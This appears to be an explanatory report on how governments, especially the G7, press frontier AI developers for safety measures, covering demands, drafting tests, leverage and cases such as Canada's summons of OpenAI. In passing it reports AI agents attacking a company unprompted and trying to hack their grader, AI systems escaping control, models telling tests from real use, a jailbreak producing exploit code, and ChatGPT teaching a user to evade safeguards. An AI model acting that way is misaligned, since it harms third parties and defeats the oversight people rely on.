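# How governments press frontier AI companies for safety guardrails, and what the G7 adds

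## The companies, the governments and the G7

Since 2023, national governments have pressed the companies that build the most capable AI systems to develop them safely. Governments use meetings, voluntary commitments, testing agreements, orders, investigations and laws. Most of the leading Western companies are American, but people use their products almost everywhere, so governments also try to coordinate with one another. One of the main forums for this is the Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of wealthy democracies that took up advanced AI under Japan's presidency in 2023.

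### Frontier models and their developers

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text or code and operating a computer. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes how developers make such models. A developer runs a very large amount of text, images or other data through a network of simple processing units. Each time the network makes an error, a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are the model's "weights". Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so whoever holds the weights largely decides who may use it and on what terms.

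Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, which keeps the number of developers small. The three that deal most with G7 leaders are OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google. The Associated Press, in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), listed their chief executives among those due at a working lunch during the G7's June 2026 summit in Evian, France. It also listed the heads of smaller developers: Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and Synthesia of the United Kingdom. Every G7 country therefore had at least one company on the list.

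Bengio and colleagues list the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi beside the American ones, and the Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than they could on a service the company runs itself.

### What a guardrail can be

A guardrail is any measure that keeps a model's development or use within safe limits. Some guardrails are built into the product, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering what users type and what the model returns. Others are company procedures, such as a rule that staff run particular tests before a release, or an "if-then" commitment to add agreed protections if a model reaches an agreed level of dangerous ability. A guardrail may also be a law that requires either of these.

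Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a written framework for managing such risks in 2025. Most of this practice is still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have started to require parts of it by law. Users can still sometimes get around technical safeguards and obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, so developers do better to layer several safeguards than to rely on one.

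Politicians use the word more loosely. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which his office set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly;
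- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Prompt reporting and outside checks are actions a company either takes or doesn't, but human control and public benefit are results, and somebody still has to work out what a developer must do to achieve them.

Statements of principle are even further from a working guardrail. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at a reception attended by executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. One principle is that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National reported that the text is not meant to shape a future regulatory system, so its effect depends on what the companies choose to do with it.

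### Three dangers

Leaders who call for guardrails tend to name the same three dangers: cyber attacks, chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control. All three appear in the text that six governments and ten companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

**Cyber attack.** A model that can find flaws in software helps both the defenders and the attackers of a network. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He gave no breakdown, and the count could have risen partly because victims had begun to look for signs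 of AI. Still, the increase is consistent with what AI developers expected. In August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter about a "limited window" for strengthening defences, which they thought might last only months, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

**Chemical and biological weapons.** The worry is that a model could guide an untrained person through work that used to require an expert. Bengio and colleagues found that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. This is weaker evidence than a record of attacks, and nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would still limit a person who had good instructions.

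**Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official concern about this risk grew during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this danger. In November, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham that on the present course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it remained "highly uncertain".

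According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*, the institute's main reason was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. This brings closer what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with no person involved. The institute also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be enough for much more capable systems. AI systems escaped human control in a series of incidents over the summer, between the February and November assessments.

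Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, and he again dismissed the concerns about it as a "hoax", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). His view matters more than most leaders' because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies.

### Why governments depend on the companies

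A government that wants to judge these dangers for itself needs the developers' help. Developers hold the models and, unless a law provides otherwise, decide who may examine them before release. They also run most of the tests and employ most of the people who know how to build these systems and probe them for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have incentives to withhold important information, and that competition can push them to put speed ahead of managing risk.

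Burnham, for example, prepared for his November appearance by speaking two days beforehand to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. According to 10 Downing Street, he pressed both men on what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. Although Britain has its own testing institute, the prime minister still had to ask the companies what they were finding.

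Even if governments knew everything the companies know, they would still lack reliable evidence of a model's risks. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what harm it can do once people use it. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so developers and governments may both miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may lock in an ineffective rule, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public unprotected.

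Some developers say they want governments to make the decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told leaders at the Evian lunch, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," as Japan Today reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Governments that make these decisions must still learn from companies like his what the next model can do.

### Why one country's rules do not suffice

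Suppose a company trains a model in California and sells access to it over the internet. French authorities can set conditions for its sale in France, but they cannot enter the company's offices in California to inspect the training. By the time the product reaches the French market, the developer has made most of the decisions that affect its safety. The French conditions also do not apply when a criminal in another country uses the same model to attack a French hospital.

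The developer's home government is in a much stronger position. The Associated Press reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and that the company complied by suspending access for every customer. The order cut off users in every other G7 country, whose governments had no part in the decision. American rules do not govern how a Chinese developer trains its models, however, and the US government cannot recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

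The Paris signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, concluded that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada included only two of the seven G7 governments, Canada and France, although the text remained open to others.

### What the G7 is

The members of the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union attends every summit, but it is not one of the seven and does not hold the presidency (Malay Mail, 2026). China and India are not members, though France invited India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea as guests to some of the discussions at Evian.

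The G7 has no founding treaty. It has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). Each year one member holds the presidency, hosts the summit, organises the meetings of ministers and officials, pays for the work and decides which outside countries to invite. France presided in 2026. In 2027 the United States, whose president has called worries about AI a hoax, will preside and set the agenda.

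The G7 cannot make law. Its leaders and ministers agree texts, which change something only if a member government turns them into law or policy, or if a company decides to follow them, as with the voluntary code of conduct for developers that the group produced in October 2023. The texts also differ in standing. A joint statement carries the agreement of all the members. The leaders issued one at Evian that promised closer coordination on advanced AI, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The presidency issues a chair's statement alone, and the other members are not bound to its wording. The digital ministers' online meeting on AI security on 20 October 2026 led to a statement of this kind, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

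The G7 has no legal powers, but it can still start lasting institutions. The French Foreign Ministry credits it with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. However, the task force did its work through a secretariat it acquired and a membership that grew far beyond the seven. On AI, the G7 has the advantage of including both the home government of the leading Western developers and the governments of several of their largest foreign markets. China's absence is a weakness, because G7 texts have no hold on Chinese developers.

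Three other bodies come up in the same discussions:

- The **G20** is a larger informal group of major economies that includes China and India as well as the G7 countries, and the United Kingdom presides over it in 2027.
- The **OECD** (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an organisation with a founding treaty, 38 member countries and a permanent staff, which carries out research and publishes developers' reports under the G7 code.
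- The **UN Security Council** has fifteen members, among them the United States and China with a right of veto, and it can take decisions that every UN member state must carry out.

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits that belong to none of these bodies. The first three were held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

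### Chronology

- **May 2023:** G7 summit in Hiroshima
- **October 2023:** G7 code of conduct for developers
- **November 2023:** AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park
- **May 2024:** AI summit in Seoul
- **February 2025:** AI summit in Paris
- **15–17 June 2026:** G7 summit in Evian
- **23 September 2026:** UN Security Council meeting on AI
- **20 October 2026:** Online meeting of G7 digital ministers
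- **9 November 2026:** Paris call for AI safety and security
- **4 December 2026:** Launch of the Dumfries House Principles

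## Deciding what to ask of a developer

A government can ask a developer to change its model, how it handles that model, or how quickly it builds the next one. Each change guards against a different danger and has a different drawback. If a leader asks only for "safe AI", the company chooses which of these changes to make.

### Eight kinds of demand

Safeguards in the model make casual misuse harder, but they also hinder honest users. A model that won't discuss a software flaw with a criminal may also refuse to discuss it with the engineer who has to repair it.

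These safeguards are of little use once a thief has copied the weights, so a government can also ask for better protection against theft. In 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress require the companies to fix this before training more powerful models. The main drawback is delay. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

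Tests can reveal a model's dangerous abilities before the public can use them. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared models to aircraft and wants the US government to block or reverse the release of any that fail. Testing delays a product and takes up skilled staff, which is hardest on small companies. Companies can also decline voluntary tests. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's testing institute.

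Some politicians want a limit that no developer may cross. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In Britain, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues for making it illegal to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at most intellectual work. A ban would prevent the worst form of loss of control if every developer obeyed it, but it would also give up any benefits from such systems. Regulators would also have to recognise a forbidden system before it was finished.

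A working shutdown mechanism limits the damage after something has gone wrong. A bill that US congressman Ted Lieu proposed in July 2026 would require companies to report incidents to the government and set a formal procedure for the response, from an initial slowdown to a complete stop. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports Lieu's complaint that the Commerce Department had to rely on an export law to hold up two Anthropic models. In a shutdown, however, customers may lose without warning a service that their work depends on.

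Disclosing known risks takes less work, because the company already has the information, and it gives banks, hospitals and other targets time to prepare. But the company decides what to write. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify them tightly enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. He thinks Anthropic already writes one document to satisfy California law and another that it actually follows. Detailed reports can also help attackers and competitors.

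Protecting employees who report dangers can partly make up for gaps in a developer's own reports, since employees often know what those reports leave out. Their disclosures could expose trade secrets, and officials have to separate real warnings from workplace grievances. 80,000 Hours sees signs that such protection could win very large majorities in the new US Congress.

Slower development would give these other measures time to catch up. It would also delay the benefits of better models and might let a less careful rival get ahead.

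### Six questions for the drafter

A company can agree to any of these demands and change nothing if the wording is loose enough. To prevent that, whoever drafts the demand should answer six questions:

- Who must act?
- On which models?
- By when?
- To what threshold?
- With what evidence?
- With what consequence for failure?

Anthropic published a framework for regulation in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply to developers that train a model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. A government agency could block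 or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

The threshold is the weak part because somebody still has to decide what "unacceptable" means. The measure of computing power will also become outdated as developers learn to build dangerous models with less of it, so Anthropic proposes an annual review and eventually moving to thresholds based on what a model can do.

### Burnham's demands under the test

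Burnham answered few of the six questions in his four demands of 30 November 2026. The table combines 10 Downing Street's wording with that of Burnham's post, which El Balad reported. A dash means he gave no answer.

| Demand | Who | Which models | By when | Threshold | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can detect faults and intervene | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Openness about the risks developers discover | Developers | – | "Quick", for incidents | – | – | – |
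| Independent experts can test models | Developers, by implication | The most advanced | – | – | The experts' findings | – |
| Misusers can't get dangerous capabilities | – | Those with the most dangerous capabilities | – | – | – | – |

Burnham was opening a negotiation, and leaders often agree on a purpose before officials work out the details. He has asked the AI Security Institute to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami in December. Those standards could fill many of the gaps. The same Downing Street announcement shows that his government can write a firmer rule. Under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, providers of essential services must report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk a fine.

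His first demand has the most gaps, but a drafter could turn part of it into a clause like this:

> A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and earns over $500 million a year from AI must be able to stop every copy running on computers it controls within 15 minutes of deciding to. Before the developer first lets the model act without step-by-step approval, and every three months after that, the AI Security Institute will plant 20 faults in a trial without telling the developer what they are. The developer's monitoring must flag at least 19, and its staff must then stop the trial within 15 minutes. The developer must give the Institute complete logs within seven days. If it fails, it must suspend all unsupervised use of the model until it passes a new trial, and pay a fine for each day that it does not.

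A planted fault might be an instruction that leads the model to contact a computer outside its permitted network. The two size limits come from Anthropic's framework. The other numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to set them by experiment. If each fault is an independent trial, a monitor that misses one fault in ten would still pass a single test about 39% of the time, but would pass four quarterly tests in a row only about 2% of the time. Repeating the test therefore helps more here than setting a strict pass mark.

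The clause covers much less than Burnham asked for. A model could pass and still do things that nobody wants if its real faults look nothing like the planted ones. The clause also leaves out smaller developers and copies that run on other people's computers. But an official can check the result without taking the company's word for it.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles answer even fewer of the six questions, by design. The text came from confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a charity, ran after King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September 2026. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes the aim as a set of human values and limits for judging choices. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the companies argued for stricter or looser wording.

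According to HeadTopics' *King Charles warns little time to lose*, the ten include statements that AI must serve people and the environment, that it should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. These describe a good outcome but don't give anyone a task. The text also recommends prudence at the frontier, which is the closest it comes to a request about pace. A company that held a model back for six weeks and one that released a model early after a good test result could both claim to have been prudent.

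The principle on foreseeable harms is better because it at least names developers and deployers as responsible. But it gives no way to work out a "proportionate" share, sets no penalty, and can't be enforced. It may also add little to existing law. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says companies are already liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Courts can order companies to pay under those rules.

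John Lazar, the president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers must still be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor the system as it changes, and be equipped to intervene. A minister could use that list to ask each company that attended the launch for the name of an accountable person, a date and a test result.

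### The dispute over a slower pace

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

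Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers could have learned little from them. Current models do show these behaviors. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if they had "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, better alignment with human values, longer testing, and research into what happens inside a model.

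*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation include a speed limit rather than a halt, which Amodei considers both infeasible and undesirable. A company that finishes a substantially more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, as Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reported. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), because it would stop the cycle of AI building AI from running away and keep people involved in it. A separate proposal would let the authorities block training or use when a model's abilities pass a threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

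The waiting period answers the six questions better than a general call to slow down because it specifies the model, the forbidden use and the number of days. A regulator would still have to define "substantially more capable" and separate research on a model's abilities from research on safety, though the same code may serve both. Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work and is less than a quarter of the minimum it wants the law to require.

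Rival chief executives supported Amodei quickly but vaguely. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to admit independent evaluators as Anthropic had, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Elon Musk said Amodei was right, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would be a much smaller concession, because the cycle of AI building AI would continue.

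The companies have also kept releasing models. Anthropic released two frontier models in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, before pausing further general releases. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's plan, notes that Google has released four since mid-October.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, objects that safe release is each company's own responsibility. If he is right, a company that isn't ready should hold back its own product and leave the others alone. The July attack counts against this view because the agents did their damage during a test, before any release. Ekonomist noted that Anthropic's Claude also got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Huang's case would be stronger if companies with good controls avoided such incidents while working at full speed,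 and if companies that caused harm reliably bore the consequences. It is weaker to the extent that one company's mistake harms people who never chose to deal with it.

Both men have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would slow down. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also break competition law, and lawyers have begun to advise on this (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

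President Trump has refused to slow AI development. He replied to the September essay that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He has also written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His more serious argument is that strict rules would let China catch up. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. This gives Trump's argument some support, since it makes it less likely that Beijing would slow down too. American voters are more cautious than Trump. In polling cited by 80,000 Hours, 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

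Much depends on the size of the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. If a 60- to 90-day wait stopped all progress, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead each time. The loss should be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with older models. A lead near 12 months, with well-protected weights, would favour Amodei's position. Trump's objection is much stronger if the lead is short or China can steal each new model.

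The case for a wait also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, has accused the big companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improvement, Scientific American reported. If the supply of chips is the main limit on progress, a ban on using new models for research would gain little time.

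Finally, someone has to show that developers can use a delay to make their models safer. Anthropic's postponement is a small test of this. If independent testers find that the model it starts training in January has fewer dangerous faults than its predecessor, and that its weights are harder to steal, Amodei will have some evidence for his central claim. If they find the model just as faulty after at least six extra weeks, that would support his critics, including those, like Casar, who think slowing down is too little.

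## Finding leverage over a developer

A company that receives one of these demands weighs the consequences of agreeing against those of refusing. A government can encourage agreement by offering data, sites and electricity for computing, public contracts or expert testing. It can discourage refusal by embarrassing the company, investigating it, taking public business elsewhere or restricting who may use its models. The company can comply, make a vague promise, sue, ask another government for help or withdraw its product.

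A developer can realistically withdraw from a country that only uses its models, but hardly from the country that hosts it. OpenAI could stop serving Canada and keep most of its customers, but leaving the United States would mean moving its staff and computers. A user country that bans a model also hurts its own hospitals and businesses, so companies will believe a threatened ban only if the market is large or another supplier is ready. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said on his way to the Evian summit that his country needed to "build out and diversify", the Associated Press reported. A second supplier would give Canada some bargaining power as well as a backup.

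The table runs roughly from the weakest lever to the strongest.

| Lever | What the company stands to gain or lose | Country that hosts the developer | Country that only uses the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting or public summons | Reputation; the chance to head off a law | Can follow up with a binding order | Can threaten rules for its own market |
| Cooperation agreement | Data, computing sites, contracts, expert testing | Can offer all of these and the help of its security agencies | Can offer the same, but the host may override the deal |
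| Investigation | Internal records, managers' time, possible penalties | Can compel people and records on its own soil | Often needs evidence from abroad |
| Loss of government business | Revenue and standing with other customers | Can be severe, especially in defence | Usually smaller |
| Restriction on who may use a model | The market for that model | Can cut off users worldwide | Can cut off only its own users |

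### Meetings and summonses: Canada and OpenAI

Private talks, such as Andy Burnham's calls to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in November, take little effort and can be frank, but they leave outsiders with no record to hold the company to. A public summons adds press attention and usually a hint of legislation, but a minister generally can't force a foreign executive to attend or to change anything.

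Canada tried a summons in February 2026, after a mass shooting killed six children and two adults in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's misuse scans had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and some were in favour. The company decided there was no credible or imminent threat and banned the account. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked OpenAI's senior safety staff to come to Ottawa and explain.

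They came on 24 February. Solomon was disappointed and said they had brought no "substantial new safety protocols", and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate AI if OpenAI didn't make changes (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Two days later OpenAI promised to improve how it refers cases to the police and how it detects banned users who return. Solomon replied that the promise lacked a detailed plan (Global News, 2026). On 4 March he met Sam Altman, who agreed to provide a report on the systems OpenAI was developing to identify high-risk users. Solomon also said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model (Global News, 2026).

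OpenAI changed its rules and said it would now report an account like the suspect's. It is less clear how much of this Canada achieved. In its letter to Solomon, OpenAI wrote that it had changed its police referral protocol "over the past several months", so at least some of the work came before the summons. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it made the changes and got no answer. The shooting and the press reports would have put pressure on the company even if no minister had acted.

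The two sides also described their agreement differently. Solomon said OpenAI would review accounts it had already flagged and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson, when asked, talked about stronger criteria but did not specifically confirm the review of old cases. When a company will not confirm everything a minister has announced, the minister has very little to enforce later.

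In September the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. It alleges that the company failed to warn the police and never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The federal government was not satisfied either, and seven months after the summons it was still asking the company for explanations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) described new evidence that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

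Geist thinks Canada was pressing for the wrong thing, and would rather have more transparency from the companies than more reports to the police. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in 100,000 of 300 million users, the police would receive the names of 3,000 innocent people. A government that summons a company within weeks of a tragedy has little time to consider this risk, and the company has a reason to offer whatever sounds best at the time.

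### Cooperation agreements: Britain's memoranda

Britain has relied more on incentives. In 2025 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These record what each side intends to do, and neither side can normally enforce them in court. They work as long as both sides expect to gain. Britain can offer developers public-sector customers, places to build, and skilled testing by its AI Security Institute, which also gives them some evidence that they took care. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

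In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which cited Politico. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Anthropic did not share Claude Mythos 5.1 with the institute. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

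Britain got the request withdrawn within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He partly credited King Charles's meeting with ministers and technology executives, which suggests that a private gathering can help even when the text it produces is vague. The decision was still Washington's. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

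A user country that wants access through a cooperation agreement has to keep both the developer and the developer's government satisfied. It also has to be careful about becoming dependent on the developer. If a ministry builds its services on a company's model in return for access to the next one, the company may end up with more leverage than the ministry.

### Investigations

Investigators can often demand documents that a minister at a meeting can only request. On 30 September 2026 an official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An inquiry like this can show whether a company's public claims about safety match its internal records. A consumer protection agency can act against a company that deceives its customers, but a company that describes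 a serious danger honestly may not have broken any law the agency enforces.

Investigations are also slow compared with the pace of new models, and they can make a company more guarded. Staff who expect a prosecutor to read their messages may write less down and volunteer less to government testers. If a country only uses the models, most of the records and witnesses are also abroad. British Columbia's lawsuit is one way around this, because a Californian court can order OpenAI to hand over evidence. The European Union can fine developers under its AI Act, which gives it more leverage than most governments in this position have.

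### Loss of government business: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest attempt to use public contracts as leverage aimed to loosen a guardrail, unlike most of the pressure described so far. In early 2026 the US defence department insisted on being free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company would not allow their use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the contract talks broke down, the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, a label it usually reserves for contractors tied to foreign adversaries, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that President Trump also told the whole federal government to stop working with the company.

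The Pentagon argued that a private company can't dictate how the government uses technology in a security emergency. Elected governments answer to voters and courts for how they use force, and a commander does need to know that a tool won't refuse an order halfway through an operation. Anthropic argued in court that the government was unlawfully retaliating against it for its position on safety.

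Much of the disagreement is about what "lawful" covers. If the law already prevents the uses Anthropic fears, the Pentagon gives up little by accepting the company's limits, and Anthropic gains little by insisting on them. If lawmakers haven't yet addressed the surveillance that AI makes possible, the contract may be the only barrier. Even someone who sides with the Pentagon on this point could object to the penalty, because the department could have bought from a competitor without calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

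By April, a federal appeals court had refused to pause the designation while the case continued, and a separate judge had blocked the wider ban on government use of Claude. The appeals court's refusal doesn't settle whether the designation was lawful, and Lawfare has called the designation "legally dubious".

Anthropic sued rather than give up its limits, so this pressure did not quickly get the Pentagon what it wanted. It may have affected other companies more. A developer could conclude from the dispute that a public promise about military use puts its government business at risk, and make no such promise. Retaliation also makes the motives for later safety measures harder to judge. When the administration acted against Anthropic again in June, outsiders had reason to wonder whether it was responding to a danger or continuing the dispute.

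### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, to find and repair software flaws. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*).

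Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because many businesses build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the order could also cover a foreign employee who used a model indirectly through such software.

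The letter cited national security as the reason but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

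Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If those results are right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat the comparison.

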